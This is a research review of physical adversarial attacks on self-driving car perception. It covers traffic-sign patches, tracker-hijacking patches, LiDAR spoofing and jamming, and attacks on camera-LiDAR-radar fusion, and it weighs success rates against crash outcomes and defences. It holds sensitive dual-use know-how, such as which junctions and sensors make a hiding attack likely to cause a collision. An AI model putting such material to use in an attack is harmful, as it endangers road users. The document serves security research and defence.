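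The prediction about appearing attacks has held up better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or logos, a method they named DiffSign. They drove two production cars of different brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the cars displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the DiffSign images for real signs. The researchers did not test a hiding attack on the same cars, so the comparison with the 6.67% is indirect, and the difference may be because the newer posters are better made.

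An appearing attack still has to work early enough to change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues also tested stop-sign posters in a driving simulator. The DiffSign poster made the car stop needlessly in all ten runs, while three older versions never did. They attribute the difference to how far away the detector can recognise each poster. In a road test, it recognised the DiffSign poster from 30 metres away but an older one only from about 15.

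Size and persistence matter for the same reason. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia. When they put the picture on a signpost in a simulator, the car stopped as it would for a real sign. On one pedestrian's T-shirt, the picture was too small and failed in all ten runs. When they split it between two pedestrians, it failed if the pair stood still but stopped the car in up to half the runs if they walked alongside the car. A brief appearance therefore seems more likely to be enough to fool a dashboard display than to change a driving decision.

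### Braking distance and tracking

In 2023, before anyone had described spatial memorization, simulations by Wang and colleagues first exposed the gap between component-level success and system-level effect. The team filmed stop signs carrying earlier hiding attacks, measured how often a detector recognised them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a complete driving loop of tracking, planning and control. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign, although the best had a component-level success rate of 71.2%.

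The 71.2% figure is inflated because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, the detector (YOLOv2, an old model) could not recognise even an unaltered sign. The patch was still counted as fully successful in those five bands. Over the four nearer bands, the average was about 35%.

The attacks mostly failed at the distances where the car still had room to stop. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. With the SIB patch on the sign, the detector recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign well before the car needed to brake.

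Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle and named the method SysAdv. The first change was to train the patches on sign sizes in the proportions that an approaching car would record, whereas earlier attackers had trained on all sizes equally. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large, and the number at a given size falls with the square of that size. The second change was to concentrate on distances at which the car could both detect the sign and still stop for it. On average, the first change alone raised the rate of stop-sign violations from zero to 20%, the second alone to 28% and the two together to about 70%.

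The original result of no violations also depended on the settings. With gentler braking, the unimproved FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph under the tracking settings of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and in 50% under those of Autoware, another driving system. Harder braking returned both rates to zero because the car could wait longer before it had to act on the sign. The result does not extend to pedestrians. An older T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before it was redesigned and about 82% afterward.

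*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence that a patch can defeat tracking. It cites an estimate that a patch which only hides an object must succeed in 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have much effect, because the tracker keeps a memory of objects between frames. The ControlLoc patch exploits this memory by making the detector report the object slightly to one side of its true position, so the tracker infers that the object is moving that way. After about three frames, the tracker has lost the real object and continues to follow the false movement.

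ControlLoc puts a patch on the back of a car rather than on a traffic sign. The patch can make a parked car appear to be in the lane, so that the autonomous car behind it stops unnecessarily, or make a car in the lane appear closer to the roadside, so that the car behind hits it. In a simulator running Baidu Apollo, the attack caused unnecessary stops in 91.3% of runs and collisions in 71.3%, for an average success rate of 81.3%. With a real car and a printed patch, it fooled the perception software in 77.5% of trials.

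The study by Ma and colleagues is less convincing as evidence about an ordinary attacker, because they needed full knowledge of the detector, though not of the tracker. In the simulator they inserted the false position directly into the driving system, at rates based on their physical trials, so the test could not show whether a LiDAR reading would have contradicted it. The collision result still shows that tracking alone is not a dependable defence against a well-informed attacker.

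In a newer simulation from *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a car drove at 20 to 40 km/h towards a stop sign with a SysAdv patch on it. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. It always stopped in time when the sign had no patch, but with the patch, missed stops rose rapidly with speed. At 40 km/h the car missed more than half its stops, even when the researchers dimmed the patch to suit its surroundings.

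The formula for hiding attacks also suggests that they are easier at higher speeds, when crashes do more harm. Doubling the speed halves the number of chances to memorise a sign, so the hiding attack in the example would succeed about 35% of the time instead of 12%.

The same study tests a defence that generates a new set of slightly different detectors while the car drives, so that an attacker cannot tailor a patch to any one of them. The defence prevented every missed stop at speeds up to 35 km/h and nearly all at 40 km/h. In a recording from a real vehicle at 20 km/h, the patches fooled the ordinary detector in 72% to 76% of frames and the defended one in 22% to 35%. Running ten detectors at once slowed one in-car computer from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4, so Wu and colleagues also built a version that switches on only when a sign that the car is tracking suddenly disappears. This version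 missed a stop in rare cases at 40 km/h, when it had too few frames to start tracking the sign.

### What a missed sign does on the road

In the tests on production cars, a successful hiding attack removed the stop sign icon from the dashboard. The driver could still see the sign itself and was still responsible for stopping. An attentive driver would probably not be in much danger, but one who had come to rely on the icon might be. A car that brakes for signs by itself would not detect the sign.

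A car that runs a stop sign hurts people only if someone is in the way. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article mainly about written signs that language models obey, states that a self-driving car with an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is plausible at an open junction, but it depends on when the other vehicle comes into view. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. If a building hides the crossing vehicle until the car is 10 metres from its path, the car will reach that path at about 25 mph, with half its original kinetic energy, even if it brakes as soon as the vehicle appears. An attacker can choose a junction with a blind corner like this, and the other driver may have no stop sign and no reason to slow down.

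A map could prevent the error altogether, because a car that already has the stop sign in its map can stop there even if the camera misses or misreads it. The car can also give less weight to a new sign that the map doesn't list. Many consumer cars may not have this backup. The 2025 study of production cars checked the manuals and websites of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no mention of any source other than the camera. The study's tests don't show how much a map would help, because the test signs stood on a car park roof, where no map could have listed them.

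Appearing attacks lead to a different kind of accident. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car slow suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. Their tests with two production cars recorded only what the display showed, so it is unclear whether either car would have braked. If one did, the harm would depend on the traffic behind it. The likely result on a slow street is an annoyed driver or a dented bumper, but on a motorway a following lorry could kill the occupants.

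So far, the attack that would make a production car too cautious works more easily and more often than the one that would send it through a junction without stopping. To cause harm, the second attack also needs cross traffic and a car with no map or additional sensor that could correct the error. This counts against the idea that the easiest attacks do the most harm, but only on slow roads, because a sudden stop in fast traffic can be as deadly as a missed stop.

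## False laser returns and the path from sensor error to crash

A LiDAR measures distance by timing light. It fires a short infrared pulse, detects the reflection and calculates

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2.

A reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the laser pulse is sent comes from about 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture that software uses to detect vehicles and people.

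An attacker can aim a laser at the sensor with the same wavelength as the sensor's own. If the attacker's pulse is stronger than the real reflection, the sensor times the wrong pulse and records the point nearer or farther along the same line of sight. Each nanosecond of timing difference moves the point by 15 centimetres. In an appearing attack, the false points form the outline of a car or a wall. In a hiding attack, a real object's points scatter to random distances, or land so close to the sensor that it discards them as unreliable.

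An attack can make a car brake for a phantom obstacle, or hide a real one so that the car hits it. Hiding is clearly worse in a town, because the car may strike a pedestrian without slowing down. A free-flowing motorway rarely has anything stationary to hide, so the main danger there is that braking for a phantom causes a rear-end collision, as with a false speed limit. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a phantom. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 43 km/h. With a two-second gap, they don't collide. Hiding is again the worse attack at the tail of a motorway traffic jam, because the car could run into the stationary queue at full speed.

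### Older and newer sensors

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces these attacks to 2015, when researchers recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back to it from a metre away. The false points could not appear closer to the sensor than the researchers' equipment, so they were little use for stopping a car. Later teams detected when the LiDAR fired and timed their pulses to match. They could then choose where each false point appeared, but they needed detailed knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern.

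A car just ahead normally produces about 2,000 lidar points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues could create only about 60 false points in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), and Sun, Cao and colleagues could create at most 200 in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). Both attacks therefore relied on detectors mistaking a sparse pattern for a car. The 2019 attack succeeded 75% of the time, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020).

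Sato and colleagues used better optics and electronics to produce more than 6,000 false points from up to 10 metres away, enough to draw a whole car. But earlier work had concentrated on a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and found that an attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

Most of the newer sensors use timing randomization, varying the interval between pulses unpredictably. An attacker can no longer tell when the next pulse will leave, so the false points land at the wrong distances. The standard deviation of this error ranged from 1.5 metres on the sensor with the least randomization to 110 metres on the one with the most. In calculations based on these measurements, a phantom car fooled five detectors in 80% to 100% of cases without randomization, but in 16% to 34% on average with it.

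The protection also depends on the detector's training data. A detector trained on the public nuScenes dataset still reported the phantom every time, while the detector supplied with Baidu Apollo did so only 10% of the time. The nuScenes detector recognises a car from as few as ten points, so even badly scattered points can fool it. This sensitivity also makes it hard to hide a real car. A manufacturer that tunes its detector to resist phantoms may therefore make hiding attacks easier.

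A sensor with pulse fingerprinting appears to send pulses in pairs, with a varying gap between them, and to accept a reflection only if the gap matches. An attacker who fires at random will occasionally match it. One such sensor, the Hesai XT32, accepted about 100 false points. That is enough to create a phantom object, so fingerprinting at this level reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average. It reduced the success of hiding attacks by 63%, because a real car still has most of its points after losing 100.

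Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to prevent attacks. More complex fingerprints would be harder to match, but they need more pulses, and eye safety limits the total laser power. If a sensor splits its power among *N* pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of the original, so four pulses would halve it.

Timing randomization is a weaker defence against hiding attacks, because the attacker only has to scatter points, not control where they land. Sato and colleagues flooded the sensor with rapid pulses without knowing its scanning pattern. In one outdoor test, this hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. Appearing attacks seemed to be easier than hiding attacks on traffic signs, but on newer LiDARs, hiding attacks are easier, and they are the kind that makes a car crash.

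The researchers then simulated a car running Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan, and varied the distance at which the attack began. When the attack began at 10 metres, the car almost always stopped in time because it had already started braking. When it began at 18 metres or more, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of three sensors, including one with timing randomization. With the XT32 the car never crashed, even though the attack had a component-level success rate of up to 32%. Sato and colleagues think object tracking compensated for the frames in which the attack succeeded. Randomization reduced component-level success by 35% on average but prevented no crashes at the longer distances.

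### A target at 60 km/h

None of these tests involved aiming a laser at a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025) that earlier teams had attacked targets moving at no more than 5 km/h, from no more than 15 metres away. Sato's team built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and turns to follow it. The device used off-the-shelf parts but also needed some expensive laboratory instruments.

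A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the attack device. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 km/h, and how often it did so without an attack. The Livox Horizon uses timing randomization and the Hesai AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting.

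| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, plus about 8 metres if its software takes half a second to respond. The attack on the Horizon kept the pedestrian hidden at distances much shorter than this. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and reappeared only at 10 metres, the car would have hit them at about 42 km/h even if it had braked immediately.

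The AT128 result is weaker than it looks. To get past the fingerprinting, the researchers needed to know roughly when the sensor was scanning the pedestrian so they could concentrate the laser's output on those moments. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without the attack, which is a safety problem in itself. The attack had a clear effect only beyond 30 metres, where the car may have just enough room to stop.

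The tests also included attacks on a small vehicle that drove itself using the open-source system Autoware. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under a hiding attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. This vehicle had an older LiDAR without timing randomization, and the test site limited its speed. The tests did not include an attack on a self-driving car with a newer sensor at road speed, so a high-speed crash is a reasonable inference from separate results.

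The device needs a flat, straight road, and the attacker must know the LiDAR's height in advance. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software hidden inside LiDARs, still describes laser spoofing as difficult to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming and timing.

Aiming is now easier than that suggests, at least on a straight road. Attacks that hide objects from the sensor also don't need precise timing if the sensor lacks fingerprinting.

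This kind of hiding attack is easy to notice because it fills part of the point cloud with random noise. Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for this noise and slow down when they find it. Recovering the hidden object is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the finished point cloud contains almost no trace of the object, so it uses the full light signal that the sensor receives instead.

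### The System Error Propagation Graph

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. It introduces the System Error Propagation Graph, a way to trace how an error moves through a machine or dies out, as it did in the XT32 simulations.

The graph has three types of node. Attack nodes are the points of entry, such as false laser pulses. Error nodes are mistakes inside the machine, such as a phantom detection or a bad plan. Impact nodes are physical results, such as hard braking or a collision. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow can have a condition that must hold before the error can spread to the next node. For example, the condition might be that the car gives LiDAR data more weight than camera data when it combines them. An arrow can also start from several nodes, for attacks that need two errors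 together.

The conditions mostly refer to attributes of the nodes. Four of them have three levels each:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker can't control the error | The error is targeted but uncertain | The attacker controls it reliably |
| Continuity | One frame | Several frames, with gaps | Every frame |
| Intensity | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Well beyond ordinary faults |
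| Distance | Close enough to need an immediate response | Will affect the vehicle soon | Too far away to affect it directly |

Two further attributes record whether the target vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time, as it does when a phantom moves.

Zhang and colleagues analyse an attack in which a phantom vehicle causes hard braking. In the direct path, the laser sensor's data produces a false detection, which leads the planner to apply the brakes. This last step requires the phantom to be close, but phantoms within 5 metres remain hard to create on modern sensors because an attacker would have to imitate the dense set of points that a nearby car produces.

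The other path uses a moving phantom at medium range. Suppose the attack works in 70% of frames. The rules limit continuity to the middle level for anything under 90%, but that is enough for the tracker to start following the phantom. The tracker fills in the missing frames, which raises continuity to the highest level. The prediction software requires that level, and it then projects the phantom's future movement. If the phantom is 30 metres ahead and drifting sideways at 1.5 metres per second, it will have moved 3 metres in two seconds, possibly into the car's lane. At 50 km/h, the car will have travelled 28 metres by then. The planner therefore brakes for a predicted conflict, although the phantom was never close.

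Zhang and colleagues consider this path feasible with existing techniques, but the LiDAR measurements give some reason to doubt it. Even on the VLP-16, the phantom's distance varied by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. At ten scans a second, the phantom would appear to move erratically at several metres per second, and the tracker would have to smooth this out. The errors are much larger on sensors with timing randomization. The path is most plausible on older LiDARs, where the attacker can still control the phantom's shape.

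### Continuity, proximity and circumstances

Because tracking filters out brief errors, a phantom meant to look like a solid obstacle has to persist, just as a hiding attack does. But once a false track exists, tracking and prediction can make it more dangerous than the original error. Zhang and colleagues showed a related weakness using recorded driving data, by changing a detected car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's existing track and started a new one, which was too short for the software to predict where the car would go.

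An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can spread in a similar way. In another demonstration, a position error of less than a metre made a nearby car appear to be about to accelerate towards the vehicle. False laser returns can also cause position errors, since many vehicles locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* and detected it by comparing the resulting position estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

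An error usually has to be near the vehicle to cause braking or a collision, and nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide. But a hiding attack doesn't always have to work at very close range, because what counts as near depends on the car's speed. At 60 km/h, an attacker who hides a pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away has already made a collision very likely.

Circumstances matter most for indirect errors, such as a delayed detection, a wrong prediction or a missed stop sign, which cause harm only with certain road layouts and traffic. Hiding a car directly ahead depends much less on these conditions. Apollo uses its vulnerable prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. The medium-range phantom could therefore fail on an ordinary marked road. Researchers tested only 4 of 59 published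 attacks on detection or positioning under sensor fusion, so most results leave out the effect of other sensors.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists in autonomous-vehicle security to each review the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. Together, the reviewers covered 13 of 38 attack categories. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Those who had written the papers may have been inclined to accept a graph in which their attack leads to a crash.

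The graphs scored lowest on how they represent uncertainty, which only 53% of the reviewers found adequate. Zhang and colleagues reply that they kept the graphs simple on purpose and that realistic experiments are still necessary. The simplification matters for any estimate of risk because two attacks with the same graph can have very different chances of success. An attack with five independent steps succeeds about 44% of the time if each step works 85% of the time, but about 8% of the time if each step works 60% of the time.

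## Attacks on combined camera, LiDAR and radar perception

When a self-driving car has both a camera and a LiDAR, the camera can still detect a pedestrian whom an attacker has erased from the LiDAR data. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how the software combines data from the two sensors.

### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the detectors' lists of objects. It typically projects each LiDAR box onto the camera image and, if the box overlaps enough with one from the camera's detector, treats the two as one object. In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before it detects anything. For example, it can project every LiDAR point onto the image, attach the visual features at that location, and run a single detector on the result. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*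 that early fusion needs more computing power and precise calibration between the sensors. Many recent designs fall in between and merge the intermediate features that each sensor's network produces.

The merging step can use either a trained network or rules written by engineers. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both used late fusion with written rules. Engineers can read and debug such rules and build safety measures into them. A trained network may be more accurate, but its behavior is harder to predict when the camera and the LiDAR disagree.

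### When the sensors disagree

Suppose an attack fools the camera 60% of the time and the LiDAR 30% of the time, whether the attacker is creating a phantom or hiding a real object. If the two successes are independent, the chances are

both sensors fooled: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

at least one fooled: 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

Which number applies depends on the combination rule.

| Rule | Chance of creating a phantom | Chance of hiding a real object |
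|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must confirm an object | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.72 | 0.18 |

An attack on a car with only the camera would succeed 60% of the time, whether it created a phantom object or hid a real one. Adding a LiDAR and requiring both sensors to agree makes phantoms much rarer, but it makes real objects easier to hide than with the camera alone. The better rule depends partly on which kind of accident is the greater danger. Requiring agreement suits a free-flowing motorway, where phantoms are more dangerous, while accepting a detection from either sensor suits a town, where hidden objects are.

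The difference is even greater for an attacker who can reach only one sensor. If the car requires both sensors to confirm an object, that attacker can't create phantom objects but can hide real ones as often as in a single-sensor car. If the car accepts a detection from either sensor, the attacker can create phantom objects but can't hide real ones.

A third sensor allows a majority vote. If an attack fools the third sensor 30% of the time, at least two of the three sensors are fooled 34% of the time, whether the attack creates a phantom or hides a real object. In both cases, the vote is fooled less often than the camera alone. Real systems may also give one sensor priority or vary the strength of their response, for instance by slowing gently for an object that only one sensor reports and braking hard for one that two report.

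All these figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that defeats several components meant to back one another up. If the LiDAR in the example were fooled only when the camera was too, both would fail 30% of the time instead of 18%. An attacker can raise that rate to nearly 100% by designing one object that fools each sensor nearly every time.

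### A printed object that neither sensor detects

Cao and colleagues hid objects from both a camera detector and a LiDAR detector by changing the objects' shape, which affects both sensors. A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera but hardly affects a LiDAR. The researchers used an optimisation program to deform the surfaces of digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's ride-in toy car by a few centimetres, until neither detector found them. The attack was white-box for both detectors.

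The researchers inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes and counted an attack as successful only if the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the object. No late-fusion rule can recover an object that both detectors miss. The attacks succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the object and the pair of detectors. Random dents of a similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so damage alone doesn't explain the effect. Objects made for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, which suggests that an attacker could succeed with somewhat less than full knowledge of the detectors.

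The physical tests were more limited. The team drove a LiDAR-equipped car around a full-size printed cube, and an older Apollo detector detected the printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. They then lost access to the car and tested the camera and LiDAR together on a miniature road, with a cone at about one-seventh scale. The detectors missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at one.

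Cao and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where a car running Apollo approached the full-size cone at 30 km/h. The car hit the printed cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Hitting a hollow plastic cone would do little harm, so the severity depends on what the attacker puts inside or behind it, such as the granite, metal or nails that Cao and colleagues mention. They did not test learned fusion or a real car driving itself towards the object.

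The best defence tested was smoothing the sensor data before detection, which cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. Retraining one of the camera detectors on examples of the attack cut the success rate to 69%.

### False points in line with a real car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that fusion helps. The researchers first tested four camera-LiDAR detectors against a simulated version of an ordinary LiDAR spoofing attack, which places false points on an empty stretch of road. Three of the detectors generally accepted the false object less than 5% of the time because nothing in the camera image matched it. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

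The researchers then found a way around this protection with a frustum attack. A single camera can detect an object's direction but can't directly measure its distance. Any object that could produce a given box in the image lies within a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. The attacker puts false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, within that car's frustum. The camera correctly detects a car in that direction, and the fusion software may then place the car at the distance of the false points.

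In the earlier example, a phantom succeeded only 18% of the time when both sensors had to confirm it. A frustum attack doesn't have to fool the camera, so its chance of success rises to 30%, the chance of fooling the LiDAR alone. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detectors, but there must be a real car in the right place and a clear line from the laser to the victim's LiDAR.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on recorded scenes. At distances of 15 to 40 metres, nearly every car was vulnerable to a phantom-object attack, and at 35 metres about half could be hidden from all but one of the detectors. These figures count a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and distance worked, so they show what an attacker could achieve by choosing the best combination each time. In nearly all cases, fewer than 20 false points were enough on average.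 A defence that checks whether laser beams pass through a supposed object missed at least 92% of the attacks, partly because a real car blocks most of the beams that would expose a phantom behind it.

The effect on driving could be more dangerous than needless braking. In one simulated case, a car was following another at motorway speed, and the attacker moved 60 false points gradually farther away over one second. This made the car ahead appear to accelerate, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. If the following car accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, it would close the gap by 4 metres and be travelling 14 km/h faster than the car in front.

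The team also aimed a real laser past a target car at a LiDAR and moved the false points nearer and farther, but the LiDAR and the laser stayed still. For Apollo, they recorded a simulated drive, altered the sensor data, ran the software on it and replayed the resulting commands, which made the car brake hard and stop in its lane. The real LiDAR was an older model, the VLP-16, and the simulated points had a spread of only about 10 centimetres along the line of sight. Timing randomization on newer sensors scatters false points far more widely, so the frustum attack would probably be much less reliable against those sensors.

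### Patches, radar and a three-sensor object

Attackers can sometimes mislead a fused detector without using a laser to interfere with its LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) tested patches that affect only the camera against five camera-LiDAR models, using recorded data. The models' mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with real objects found and falls with false reports, dropped from 0.824 to 0.353. The LiDAR data was intact throughout, but the models relied too heavily on the camera image to use that data to correct their errors.

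Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, which fog and darkness hardly affect, so it seems well suited to breaking ties between the camera and LiDAR. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked all three sensors at once. On a real vehicle testbed, two small, cheap objects continuously hid a target vehicle from the perception system. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, describes the object as combining a smooth metal surface that deflects radar, a colour patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with the LiDAR.

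The object causes a common-cause failure by combining parts that each target one sensor. This is the strongest physical evidence against relying on the number of sensors, because the test involved camera, LiDAR and radar on a real vehicle. However, the main result concerns detection rather than driving.

### Old data with a new timestamp

Fusion also depends on timing. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 images a second and LiDARs 10 to 20 scans, so the software has to match each scan with an image. It usually picks the pair with the closest timestamps, provided the difference is within a set tolerance. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by giving an old scan a new timestamp. The software then combines the current image with a scan of where things used to be. Both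 are genuine, so a check for fake objects finds nothing wrong.

Delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced a detector's mean average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a tracking model's accuracy by 73%. The detectors relied mainly on the LiDAR and the tracker mainly on the camera, so the sensor whose delay does the most damage may differ between tasks, even on the same car.

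The 88.5% figure probably exaggerates how many objects the car fails to detect. The score counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the real object by a set amount. With a common overlap threshold of 70%, a box for a car 4.5 metres long fails once it is about 0.8 metres out of place lengthwise. At 10 scans a second, a one-frame delay produces that error for any car whose speed relative to the sensor is about 29 km/h or more. The software may still detect the car but misplace it by a metre or so. Such errors can still matter, because the attack caused both collisions and braking for phantom objects in a full simulation with Autoware.

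To falsify timestamps, an attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network or one of its sensor units. Shahriar and colleagues built a testbed with automotive Ethernet to show that the attack works on real network hardware. In-vehicle clocks often synchronise through a protocol with no built-in authentication, and the message system common in robots doesn't check by default who sent a message. An attacker with this access might prefer to send a false steering command, as in the Jeep attack. Falsifying timestamps becomes attractive when a gateway or authentication protects the steering but not the clock.

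### Coordinated phantoms and unequal sensors

The frustum attack uses the camera's correct detection of a real car. *Cross-Modal Phantom*, by Khan and Hasan (2026), instead proposes creating the same nonexistent object in both sensors, with an infrared projector for the camera and false returns for the LiDAR. The researchers did not build the attack hardware but edited the image and LiDAR data in 400 recorded scenes. The detector reported the phantom in 342 of them (85.5%). The detection rate was 88% for phantom cars and 83% for phantom pedestrians.

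The 85.5% success rate applies only once both physical attacks have worked. With the earlier chances of 0.6 and 0.3, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.855, or about 15%. Both false signals would also have to arrive within the same cycle of roughly a tenth of a second and line up in space while the car moves. It is also unclear how much the false image contributed. Hallyburton and colleagues class the detector, PointPillars, as LiDAR-only. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that first adds image features to the LiDAR points, but their headline figure doesn't separate the image's effect from that of the points.

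Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked the camera and radar separately to see which mattered more. They tested two object detectors and three distance estimators, all combining camera and radar, on recorded data with eight kinds of image distortion and three kinds of radar error. Strong vertical motion blur reduced both object detectors' scores by about 25% and increased one distance estimator's average error fivefold. Deleting 70% of the radar points reduced the detectors' scores by less than 3%. Even the most damaging radar error, a false distance, reduced them by at most 8%.

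The 25% figure may understate the danger ahead of the car, because the researchers distorted images from only the front camera, one of six on each vehicle in the dataset. Under most of the strongest distortions, the scores for one detector were almost identical, at about 0.353. This suggests that the detector was already missing nearly everything in front and that the remaining score came from the other five cameras.

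The detectors generally use the camera image to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. A false radar echo on an empty road therefore has little effect. But if the detector misses a real vehicle in the image, the radar data may not be enough to recover it. Adding radar in this way improves accuracy in normal conditions but does little to stop an attacker from hiding an object from the camera.

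### From detection to driving

These studies differ in how far they followed an attack from the sensor towards the road.

| Study | Physical test | Furthest effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | LiDAR on a real car; camera and LiDAR in miniature | Collisions in simulation |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Laser and LiDAR, both stationary | Emergency braking in a simulated replay |
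| Zhu and colleagues | Three sensors on a real vehicle testbed | Target vehicle continuously undetected |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Automotive network hardware | Collisions and needless braking in simulation |
| Khan and Hasan | None | False detections in recorded data |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Worse detection and distance estimates in recorded data |

The closest evidence from a real self-driving car concerns accidental faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated faults such as a cracked camera lens, raindrops and a LiDAR knocked out of position. They ran the Apollo driving system with and without each fault to identify which safety violations the fault caused. More than 60% of the violations found in simulation also occurred when they tested a real vehicle running Apollo. Fusion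 therefore doesn't always make up for a damaged sensor, and someone who can touch the car could deliberately cause some of the same faults with very little skill.

Researchers have tested only 4 of the 59 detection and localization attacks in the review by Zhang and colleagues against sensor fusion. The other 55 might fail against a fused system, but some might work, as the camera patches did. A success rate from a single-sensor test is therefore weak evidence of whether the attack would work on a robotaxi.

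### Whether fusion adds a weakness or a cost

Khan, Islam and Hasan argue that fusion is itself an attack surface because an attacker can target the logic that reconciles the sensors. The opposing view is that fusion makes attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues conclude from benchmark studies that fusion makes systems more robust against attacks on one sensor, but acknowledge that attackers who plan for fusion can still succeed.

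Several attacks defeated the protection that fusion was expected to provide, but they don't show that fusion made the systems more vulnerable. Cao and colleagues counted a success only when both detectors missed the object, so a car with either sensor alone would have missed it too. The frustum attack also worked on all three LiDAR-only detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested, so fusion did not create that weakness.

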